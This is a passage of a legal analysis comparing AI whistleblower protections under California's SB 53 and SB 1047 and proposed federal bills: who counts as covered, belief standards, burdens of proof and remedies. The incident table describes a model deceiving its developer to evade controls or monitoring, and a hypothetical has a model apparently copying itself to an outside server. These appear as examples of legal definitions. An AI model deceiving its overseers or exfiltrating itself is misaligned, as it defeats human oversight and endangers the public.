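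SB 53's danger clause would probably survive, because it bars companies from punishing employees for what they disclose, while the act's list concerns what the developer itself discloses. A company could argue that the clause is an obligation "with respect to" transparency, but that would be a very broad reading of the phrase. The act also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so section 1102.5 and New York's whistleblower law should survive too.

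Californians could still lose something, because much of SB 53's practical value comes from letting employees report breaches of its other rules. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes, so employees could report breaches of the FRONTIER Act instead, but some of that Act's rules are weaker. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act penalizes developers for false statements only in their transparency reports, the disclosure statements that large developers file to register, and the reports that the very largest developers file after an outside assessment. For transparency reports, the developer must also have known that the statement was inaccurate or misleading.

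In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, praised the act for setting uniform standards in place of separate rules in every state. Uniformity is a reasonable goal for reports and audits, since a developer would otherwise have to prepare several versions of the same document. It is a weaker reason to override state whistleblower laws, because a company can comply with all of them by not retaliating anywhere.

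On November 19, Trahan circulated a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Under Trahan's approach, SB 53's danger clause should survive, particularly if the federal bill still had no whistleblower clause to compare it with.

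Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) on April 27, 2026. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals, which Broadband Breakfast says include support for AI whistleblowers. The package may well reuse language from H.R. 3460, since both men also back that bill, but the description is too brief to confirm this.

| Proposal | Can people report a danger that breaks no law? | Likely effect on SB 53 |
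|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 | Yes, if someone has failed to respond appropriately | None |
| Senate amendment 6115 | Yes, according to Sayidali and colleagues | Probably none |
| Great American AI Act draft | Unclear, though it has whistleblower protections | Could override it for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | No whistleblower clause | Overrides reporting duties but probably not the danger clause |
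| Trahan's November outline | Unclear | Keeps provisions that are more protective than federal law |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Unclear | Unclear |

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and H.R. 3460 went to the House Education and Workforce Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that, as of late November, neither H.R. 3460 nor H.R. 8516 had reached a markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that he might combine several AI bills for a floor vote in December.

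In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500, which described the bill as still pending on November 5, did not name an objector or give a reason. A senator can block such a request because of the bill's wording, its cost, or an unrelated dispute, so the failed attempt is little evidence of what opponents think of the definition.

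The defense bill offered a better chance, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. But filing an amendment is only a first step. The Congressional Record on GovInfo shows that other amendments Grassley filed to the same bill, S. 4784, were ordered "to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take them up but had not yet added them to the bill.

House and Senate leaders were still settling the final text when Maggie Eastland reported on it in Business Standard on December 4. She expected them to release it within days and named three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment that they had agreed to include. She didn't mention whistleblowers, but her article was about export controls, so the omission is only weak evidence that amendment 6115 was left out. If the final text leaves out the amendment and Congress doesn't pass S. 1792 separately before its term ends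 on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, though they could then revise it to cover the first warning.

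## Who is protected: employees, contractors and former staff

Many people who learn about dangerous AI models are not employees of an AI company. Some are contractors the company hired to look for faults in its models, some work for outside testing organizations, and some have resigned. The three texts treat these groups very differently, and SB 53 also distinguishes among a company's own employees by job.

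### Three definitions

SB 1047 would have protected every employee of a developer and of its contractors, whatever their job. The bill also counted corporate officers as employees, but it counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm".

SB 53's danger clause protects a covered employee, defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of ...". The wording closely resembles SB 1047's, but here it restricts which employees qualify, and the definition leaves out contractors and advisers. "Responsible for" is probably narrower than SB 1047's "involved with", since a person can help with a safety test without being responsible for it.

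The federal bill does not limit protection to people in particular jobs. The U.S. Senate text's definition of a covered individual includes "an employee, including a former employee" and "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor".

The table covers cases where the company falls within each law and the person wants to tell an official about a danger that breaks no law. In the cases for the federal bill, someone has also already failed to respond to the danger.

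| Person | SB 1047 | SB 53's danger clause | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Yes | Probably, if she protects models from theft or tampering | Yes |
| Product engineer | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Contract red-teamer (hired to probe a model for faults) | Yes | Only if California law treats her as an employee | Yes |
| Outside evaluator who works for another organization | Probably | Probably not | Yes against her own employer, less clearly against the developer |
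| Board member who isn't an executive | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Job applicant | No | No | Probably not, unless she is also a former employee or contractor |

### Two tiers of employee in California

Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, but only a covered employee can report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law.

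Suppose a safety researcher and a product engineer at a large frontier developer read the same memo. In it, managers accept that a new model could help untrained people make a nerve agent and decide to release it anyway. If the company's published safety framework rules out such a release, both employees are protected from being fired for reporting it to the attorney general. If the framework allows the release, SB 53 protects only the researcher.

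Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. LawAI thinks any employee who uses the channel to report a violation should have protection under section 1102.5, but is unsure whether companies will let everyone use it.

Covered employees who internally report a danger that breaks no law are protected only if they tell someone with authority over them or "another covered employee" with authority to look into the problem. A researcher might have no protection for telling the company's general counsel if he neither supervised her nor was a covered employee.

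### The four critical safety incidents

A court has to decide whether someone is a covered employee by comparing her job with the four events that section 1107 of the Labor Code, as printed by FindLaw, calls critical safety incidents. The right-hand column below is inferred from the definition and is not part of the law.

| Critical safety incident | Staff whose work it most clearly covers |
|---|---|
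| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or takes them, and this causes death, injury or property damage or loss | Security engineers who guard the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Researchers who test for help with weapons or for autonomous cyberattacks, and engineers who build safeguards |
| The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured | Staff who monitor models and can shut them down |
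| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Researchers who study deceptive behavior and engineers who build monitoring tools |

An employee can qualify before any of these events happens, because the definition refers to the risk of an incident. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons is assessing the risk of the second event, even if the model never harms anyone.

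The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines the term twice. The definition for incidents that companies must report to the state covers only frontier models, and for stolen or altered weights it requires death or bodily injury. A theft that cost a company $10 million but hurt nobody would ordinarily not be reportable. The Labor Code definition covers any foundation model and counts property loss, so an engineer who works to prevent such a theft can still be a covered employee.

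CalMatters' collection of the bill's drafts shows that, before the September 2025 amendments, the list of reportable incidents also included any unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not harm followed, and the first time a model reached a danger threshold set by its developer. Legislators narrowed the list in the same amendments that made it the test for who could report a danger. If they had kept the entry on thresholds, staff who measure models' dangerous abilities would have had a particularly clear claim to protection. Those staff now have to rely mainly on the entry about catastrophic risk, which should be enough for most of them.

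### How much responsibility is enough

LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of "responsible for". The broad reading would cover a substantial share of a company's employees, including anyone with some responsibility for information security. The narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks.

The text supports a fairly broad reading. It lists assessing, managing and addressing risk as alternatives and doesn't mention job titles or teams, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally. An engineer who maintains a filter against requests for weapons instructions is addressing a risk even if she reports to the product department.

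The best support for the narrow reading is the bill's history. Legislators replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee" in September, and that change would have had little effect if nearly everyone still qualified. A court would probably look for an actual duty connected with one of the four incidents. On that approach, someone who designs a chatbot's menus would not be a covered employee just because they happened to see an alarming test result. The San Francisco engineer whose company dropped a cyberattack test would qualify if running the test was her job, but probably not if she only heard about the decision in a planning meeting.

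Even a sensible middle reading leaves the company some control over who is protected, because the company assigns the work. Suppose it moves a safety researcher to its advertising team on Monday, and on Tuesday she writes to the attorney general about a danger she found the previous month. The act doesn't specify when she must have been responsible for the risk. Removing her protection while her knowledge is still fresh would make little sense, but the employer could point out that the definition describes the job she has now.

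The notice rules may help employees work out whether their company considers them covered. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices (with equivalent notice for new and remote staff) or in writing every year. If a company writes to particular people each year, those on its list have good evidence that it regarded them as covered. But a cautious company can avoid drawing up a list by using workplace notices instead.

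### Contractors and outside evaluators

A contract red-teamer in California may be an employee in law even if her contract calls her something else. Under the state's "ABC test", a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 997* (2020) explains that the test applies to the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rules. The company must prove three things:

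- the worker is free from its control and direction;
- she does work outside the usual course of its business;
- she has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

An AI developer might find the second hard to prove, because testing its own models is a normal part of its business. But the law has exceptions, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2257* (2020) revised some of them, including those for professional services. A red-teamer who ran her own consulting firm might fall within one of these exceptions.

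LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, suggests in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that developers check their contractors' practices, because California defines employees broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. A red-teamer who works through a staffing agency might therefore have a claim against the developer. But she would first have to show that she counts as the developer's employee, and she might not know whether she does when she decides whether to speak.

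An evaluator employed by an independent testing organization has a weaker case. SB 53 restricts only frontier developers, so her employer could fire her for a report without breaching it. If the developer retaliated by demanding her removal from the project, she could argue that she is literally "an employee" who assesses the relevant risks, since the definition doesn't specify whose employee. But a court would be unlikely to accept that argument, because it would restore protection to people whom legislators had deliberately removed.

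SB 1047 dealt with this problem by also forbidding the developer's contractors and subcontractors to retaliate. A testing organization under contract to the developer could not have dismissed its own evaluator for her report. Under the federal bill, the organization, as her employer, could not punish her either. The bill also bars an employer from retaliating "indirectly". That might cover a developer that pressed the organization to fire her, but it doesn't clearly cover one that stopped hiring the organization.

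An unpaid adviser would be better protected under SB 1047 than under the federal bill. The federal definition of an employer depends on paying "any compensation" for work, so a professor who tested a model without pay might have no protection.

### Directors, former staff and applicants

The San Francisco Public Press lists board members among the people SB 1047 would have protected, but the bill's final text names corporate officers, not directors. A director who was also chief executive would have qualified, but a director with no other role would have had to argue that she was an unpaid adviser or a contractor who worked on the risk.

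SB 53 requires a large developer to share disclosures made through its anonymous channel with its officers and directors every quarter, except with those accused of wrongdoing. A director may read a detailed warning about a lawful danger and decide that management is ignoring it, but she has no protection if she passes it to the attorney general. The federal bill doesn't name directors, though one who received a fee might argue that she was covered as an independent contractor.

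Former staff have the clearest protection under the federal bill, which bans retaliation in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. The ban would probably cover a threat to cancel a former employee's vested equity if the company made the threat because that person had reported to a regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo faced this kind of pressure under OpenAI's exit documents. The bill would not protect public criticism, because it covers only disclosures to officials and people inside the company.

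SB 53 may still help people who sign restrictive agreements as they leave. A frontier developer may not "enter into" a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and a researcher who signs on her last day is still an employee. But if she first contacts the attorney general six months later, the company could argue that she is no longer a covered employee. This problem does not arise for an employee fired for a report she made while working there.

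None of the texts names job applicants, so one who noticed a danger during an interview would probably have no claim unless the company had paid her for a trial project. The federal bill forbids blacklisting, which should protect a former employee whose old company warns others not to hire her.

### How SB 53 lost its contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, and Governor Newsom's working group had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators narrowed the protections to covered employees between September 2 and 5, 2025, about a week before the final votes.

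The same amendments that removed protection for contractors at the largest companies also protected covered employees at smaller ones. The previous version applied only to large developers, while the final whistleblower rules apply to all frontier developers.

Sunny Gandhi told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Senator Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, which is the best evidence about who wanted the narrower coverage. Other records do not identify the companies. Wiener's spokesperson declined to tell the newspaper who had taken part in the late changes. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but it released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical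 assistance". Neither statement shows that TechNet or Anthropic asked for contractors to be removed.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among eight opponents. The objections it reprints come from the Chamber of Progress, which complained about vague risks and burdensome paperwork, not about who would be protected. The analysis lists Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, as supporters four days after the amendments. Both groups later told the newspaper that they had backed an early draft and were unhappy with the narrower protections.

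### Is the limit justified?

LawAI sees one advantage in the limit. Employees responsible for serious risks are likely to understand them best, so their reports should be better informed. A product engineer who hears part of a conversation about a failed test may not know that the safety team has already fixed the problem. Fewer mistaken reports would also mean less work for officials. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, for its duties under the bill, which include reviewing incident reports and enforcing the rules.

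These are reasonable aims, but the law already discourages badly informed reports by requiring employees to have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with incomplete information will often fail to meet that standard. Contractors may also know more about a danger than employees do. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so a contractor may have run the evaluation herself while the covered employee only read her summary.

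The limit is also poorly suited to protecting trade secrets. Covered employees often know the most about a company's unreleased models and their weaknesses, and the danger clause lets them take that information to officials. Every other employee can do the same when reporting a violation. Excluding contractors addresses a narrower worry, that a contractor may also work for a rival, but the new right would let her inform only an official or a responsible person at the developer.

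Luskin objects that SB 53's definition leaves out many well-qualified people, including consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect both groups. If this is right, SB 53 leaves out a large group that lawmakers chose to protect in other dangerous industries.

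Someone who reports a danger is also easier to identify when the protected group is small. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who had used the anonymous channel, especially if only covered employees had access to it. If six people work on biological risks and one of them reports a danger in that area, managers may need only a few guesses to identify that person.

The critics have the stronger case, particularly about red-teamers and evaluators. If legislators mainly wanted well-informed reports, SB 1047's definition was a better way to get them. It protected all employees, but outsiders only if they worked on the risk.

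### Which employers the laws reach

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers. The threshold is 10^26 operations used to train a model, counting both the original run and later training. A company that used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to improve it would be a frontier developer, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The rules would not apply to a company that stopped at 9 × 10^25, no matter how dangerous its model was.

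The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold for being "large". Smaller frontier developers don't have to provide the anonymous channel, but the ban on retaliation still applies to them.

As of January 26, 2026, LawAI counted two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. This is probably an undercount, because LawAI included only companies publicly known to have crossed the threshold. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, describes Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Developers have also trained more powerful models since January, so the number has probably grown. An employee who can't find out how much computing power her company used may not know whether SB 53 protects her.

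It is also unclear whether the act covers companies that modify other developers' models. The act adds the computing used for "the original training run" to that used for the developer's later changes. A startup that makes small changes to a model another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could argue that only its own computing counts, while an employee could argue that the original training counts too. SB 1047 addressed such cases by treating a company as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

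California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." The whistleblower rules use those definitions, so a change would affect employees' rights as well as companies' reporting duties.

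The federal bill has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would cover a startup that modified another company's model, a staffing agency that supplied a red-teamer and a laboratory that tested the result. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, objected to a threshold based on the cost of computing because it could exclude "smaller models that pose significant real-world risks".

Legislators set the threshold to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". As with the casualty threshold, this reason supports limiting costly reporting duties more than limiting a ban on retaliation.

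## What a whistleblower must believe and what must be proved

When a whistleblower reports a danger, she needs good enough grounds for believing it is real, but she never has to prove that it is. If her employer punishes her and she sues, she has to show that she had those grounds and that the report contributed to the punishment. She can win even if the model turns out to be harmless, but she can lose if the company fired her for something else, no matter how dangerous the model turns out to be.

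### Reasonable belief and good faith

The three texts use different phrases for what the person must believe.

| Text | Report to an official | Anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable cause to believe | Good faith |
| SB 53's danger clause | Reasonable cause to believe | Good faith |
| Federal bill | Reasonably believes | The bill requires no such channel |

"Reasonable cause to believe" and "reasonably believes" probably mean the same thing. The person must actually hold the belief (the subjective part), and the facts she knows must support it (the objective part). "Good faith" requires only an honest belief.

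SB 53 takes its phrase from section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, and rulings on that law illustrate both parts of the test. James Carter failed the subjective part because he reported a football coach without thinking that anyone had broken a law. The worker who made a reasonable mistake about the Equal Pay Act satisfied both parts. Under SB 53's danger clause, an employee who privately thinks a model is safe but reports it to gain leverage in a pay dispute would fail the subjective part. An employee who dislikes her manager but sincerely fears the model would pass that part, since none of the texts requires a pure motive.

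For federal employees, the objective part is the "disinterested observer" test, which the Federal Circuit set out in *Lachance v. White* (1999) and Congress wrote into the federal employees' statute in 2012. An employee meets it if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee", could reasonably conclude that they showed wrongdoing. Facts that come to light later don't count against her unless she could easily have found them at the time, and her conclusion need only be one that a reasonable observer might reach. But the court added that an employee's purely subjective view is not enough, even if her colleagues share it.

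A court applying the federal AI bill would more likely look to cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law for staff of listed companies, because the bill borrows much of that act's structure. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's appeal board compared the employee with a reasonable person who had the same training and experience. By that standard, a court should accept that a virologist at an AI company may see danger in a test result that means nothing to a programmer, but she will find it harder to excuse a mistake that no virologist would make.

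Supporters of the federal bill sometimes describe its standard too loosely. The National Whistleblower Center (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that a whistleblower need only believe "in good faith" that there could be a violation. It relied on *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners* (1993), in which a federal appeals court held that a non-frivolous complaint does not have to survive later scrutiny. That ruling protects people who turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't follow that a sincere person with no supporting facts would meet the bill's "reasonably believes" standard.

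Employers have the opposite worry, that a whistleblower will only have to claim to be afraid. This worry came up in 2022 over a California bill to let workers leave dangerous workplaces during emergencies. CalChamber's *Job Killer Bill Excuses Workplace Absenteeism, Endangers Worksites* (2022) complained that under an early draft, "All an employee would have to do is say they feel unsafe." As the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup's *Employers Beware* explains, the final law protects the worker only if a reasonable person would conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury. The employer's compliance with relevant safety rules also matters, if the worker knew about it. SB 53 has no such definition, but a court could reasonably take the same approach and consider any safeguards that the employee knew about.

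### The gap in the anonymous channel

LawAI noticed that SB 53 lets some people use the anonymous channel without protecting them if the company finds out who they are. A covered employee at a large developer may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

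A researcher who monitors a model might find unexplained gaps in its activity logs on three nights. She honestly fears that the model is copying itself to an outside server, but she has no evidence of where a copy might be or what harm it could do. She is entitled to use the channel, and she reports her fear anonymously. Her managers guess that one of six people wrote the report, work out that it was her and dismiss her for it. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies to look for the author of an anonymous report. If a court decides that the three gaps didn't give her reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk, she has no retaliation claim under the danger clause.

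She would have two other arguments, neither of them certain:

- **The company broke its duty to provide the channel.** SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosure. If managers identify the people who use it and dismiss them, the process is hardly anonymous or reasonable.
- **She was exercising a right under the Labor Code.** A summary from the California Department of Industrial Relations describes section 98.6 of the code as protecting the exercise of "any other right protected by the Labor Code". Use of the channel is arguably such a right. According to the department's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, section 98.6 also creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected activity, which the employer can rebut.

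The managers might also fire the wrong one of the six. Section 1102.5 covers an employee whose employer merely "believes" that he disclosed something or might. SB 53's danger clause and the federal bill both omit those words. On a literal reading, a man fired over a colleague's warning about a danger that broke no law has no claim, because he made no disclosure.

The mismatch looks more like an oversight than a choice. SB 1047 had it too, because its ban on retaliation covered only disclosures to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner. Yet under the bill's final text, contractors' staff who used the internal channel were to get "the same anonymity and protections against retaliation" as the developer's own staff, as if those employees were already protected when they used it.

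Letting people use an internal channel on weak evidence makes sense because the company can investigate an odd observation early and with little effort. The same reason supports protecting the people who use it. Under the present wording, a careful researcher would wait until she had reasonable cause, and the company would learn of her concern later. Legislators could fix this by forbidding retaliation for good-faith use of the channel.

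### Evidence about an uncertain risk

An employee who reports a risk can be right even if the harm never happens. The probability of the harm is different from the strength of her evidence for it. An employee with excellent evidence of a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster has a more reasonable belief than one who has heard a rumor that disaster is certain, although a court could still decide that a 1-in-1,000 danger is too unlikely to be "specific".

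**Test results** are usually the best evidence, even when the sample is small. Suppose a model gives an untrained tester workable instructions for spreading a lethal virus in 3 of 50 sessions. The observed rate is 6 percent, but with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 percent. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once at a 6 percent rate, and about an 18 percent chance even at a 1 percent rate. The company might call the result inconclusive, but uncertainty about the rate does little to weaken a belief that the model can help an attacker.

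She would still need some reason to think that the instructions would work outside the test and that the release safeguards wouldn't stop them. Under SB 53, she would also need some reason to think that an attack could pass the casualty threshold.

An employee with no bad result to report is in a weaker position. Fifty sessions without a success are still consistent with a true rate of nearly 6 percent, but an employee who relied on that alone would be citing only a possibility that the test had not ruled out.

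If a company's own risk team estimated a 5 percent chance of a serious incident, the company will struggle to argue that no reasonable person could take the risk seriously. But an estimate made before the company added safeguards doesn't show how dangerous the model is with them, and an employee who knows about the safeguards should address them in her report.

When specialists disagree about the same results, an employee can reasonably side with those who are worried if she can point to facts that support their view. Public disagreement about whether AI might cause human extinction is less useful to her, because it has little bearing on whether one company's next release is dangerous.

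**Partial access.** Developers often restrict who may see details of unreleased models, so an employee may know about a failed test but not about the repair. Under the disinterested observer test, a court would also consider facts she could easily have found. Her belief would look careless if the repair was described in a folder she opened every day, but the company can't fairly blame her for not reading a folder it had locked her out of. She can improve her position by asking what happened after the test and keeping a record of the answer, even if it is a refusal.

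### Proving why the employer acted

If she goes to court, the main dispute will often be about the employer's reasons. FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1 sets out two steps for a civil action under SB 53:

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the action against her.
2. The developer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had made no disclosure.

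"Clear and convincing" means highly probable. If jurors think it 60 percent likely that the company would have fired her anyway, the company has not met that standard and she wins.

The first step is clumsily worded because it refers to "an activity proscribed by this section", but the section proscribes retaliation, not disclosure. Legislators copied the phrase from section 1102.6, which sets the burdens of proof for the general whistleblower law. The California Supreme Court had already interpreted the phrase in that section to mean the employee's protected whistleblowing, so the wording should cause no problems.

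That reading comes from Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in hardware stores. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colors nobody had ordered, so the stores would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to end the practice, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson had been missing sales targets and was on a performance improvement plan. PPG fired him some months later.

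The trial court applied an older test from discrimination law, *McDonnell Douglas*, which required Lawson to prove that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. He could not, so he lost without a trial. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that this was the wrong test. An employer can have a genuine complaint about an employee's sales and also want to punish him for whistleblowing, and section 1102.6 does not require the employee to disprove the genuine complaint. PPG warned that "meritless claims" would reach trial. Kruger replied that an employer can still win before trial with strong enough evidence on the second step, and that PPG should take any complaint about the standard to the legislature. The National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation* reports that the case went back to the trial court to decide, under the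 correct test, whether PPG had retaliated.

SB 1047's whistleblower section had no rule on burdens of proof, so a court would have had to choose a test for reports of danger. SB 53 is clearly better on this point.

The federal bill takes its two steps from an aviation law, section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same steps (Holland & Knight, 2024), as do about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). The leading case on these steps is therefore likely to guide courts on AI claims.

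That case is *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's customers and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, or hostility, and held that Murray needed to prove only that reporting the pressure contributed to his dismissal.

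*Lawson* seems to conflict with this, because Kruger wrote that section 1102.6 "does require proof of retaliatory intent". But the difference is mostly in vocabulary. Morrison Foerster read *Murray* as keeping intent as an element while dropping animus. In both systems, the employer must have treated the whistleblower worse at least partly because of the report. A manager who likes the whistleblower and regrets firing her has still retaliated if the reason was that her report might delay a launch.

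Courts disagree about how small a contribution is enough. According to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*, the judge told Murray's jury that a factor counts if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. In February 2025 the Second Circuit overturned the verdict again because it considered those words too loose, since the report must actually have contributed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the looser wording, and Kruger quoted it with approval. An employee in San Francisco might therefore find the first step slightly easier than one in New York would.

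The U.S. Senate text of the federal bill applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints before the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't repeat them for court cases. An employer could argue that in court the employee must meet the usual, stricter meaning of "because of", under which she loses if the company would have fired her anyway. The better reading is that the same burdens apply in court too, since her claim shouldn't become harder to prove just because the department was slow. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

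### One dismissal under both systems

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in San Francisco tests a large frontier developer's models for biological risk. On March 2 she finds that an unreleased model guided untrained testers through making a lethal virus in 12 of 40 sessions. Her managers discuss the result the next day and keep the release date without adding a safeguard. On March 9 she writes to the US Department of Justice, a permitted recipient under both SB 53 and the federal bill, and attaches the test file. Her manager learns of the letter and messages a colleague that the researcher is "now a threat to the launch". On March 23 the company fires her for copying the file to her own laptop, which its security policy forbids.

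Her belief should satisfy both texts. The test result gives her reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk, and the release date means the danger is close. For the federal bill, she also has grounds to think her managers failed to respond appropriately, because she knows they saw the result and changed nothing.

The manager's message and the two-week interval make it likely that the letter contributed to her dismissal. She can admit that she broke the security policy, since neither system requires her to show that the company's reason was false.

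The outcome then depends on how the company treats other people who copy files. The Supreme Court's version of the second step compares her with an otherwise identical employee who made no report. If two colleagues had copied similar files that year and received only warnings, the company would probably lose. If it had fired the last five people who did so, it might well win, however angry her manager was.

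She has a further argument in California, because SB 53 bars the developer from enforcing a policy that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. If she copied the file only to send it to the government, she can argue that the company's reason was not independent of her disclosure. The company would reply that she could have described the result without taking the file.

That argument is harder to make under the federal bill, which protects only a "lawful act" and has no equivalent clause about company policies. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of law, but this doesn't clearly cover a danger that breaks no law. So the lack of a violation could still count against her, even under a statute written to avoid that requirement. Her safest course in either system would be to describe the result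 in her letter and say where the file is, without taking it.

The procedures also differ. In California she could sue immediately. Under the federal bill she would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court only if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The National Whistleblower Center praises the bill for giving people at least three years to file a claim, but the bill's long time limits apply to the court case. The aviation law allows only 90 days for the complaint to the department, and the bill sets no other deadline for it, so if she waited a year to complain, she might never reach court.

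### What she could recover

| | SB 53's danger clause | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | Probably, as damages | Twice the back pay, with interest |
| Other losses | Probably, as damages | Compensatory damages |
| Penalty paid to her | Up to $10,000, if section 98.6 applies | None |
| Legal fees | The court may award them | Included if she wins |
| Return to her job | Possible by injunction while the case continues | Reinstatement if she wins |
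| Jury trial | Not mentioned | Guaranteed in court |
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

The $10,000 penalty is small, and it is doubtful that it applies when someone reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI treats it as the penalty for retaliation under SB 53. But in FindLaw's copy of section 1102.5, the penalty clause applies to "each violation of this section", and the danger clause is in a different section. Someone who reports a breach of SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5, while a report of danger alone may need section 98.6, which has a penalty of the same size. As of June 2026, the state's list of retaliation laws enforced by the Labor Commissioner didn't include the danger clause.

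LawAI is right that $10,000 won't deter a large developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. SB 53 has a much larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, but it applies to failures in publishing, reporting and following a safety framework, not to retaliation.

Damages and legal fees matter more. The danger clause provides for civil actions and fees but does not mention damages. A court would probably allow them anyway, and SB 53 also gives a dismissed employee something Carter lacked, a statute on which to base a claim under the public-policy exception. Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One* reports that Murray's jury awarded him $903,300, including $653,300 in back pay, and that his legal fees and costs came to nearly $1.77 million. The appeal court overturned the verdict, but few people could bring such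 a case at all if they had to pay that much in fees and costs themselves.

The federal bill would be more generous. If the researcher earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, the bill would double her back pay from $600,000 to $1.2 million. The National Whistleblower Center says the doubling serves much the same purpose as punitive damages, without their very heavy burden of proof.

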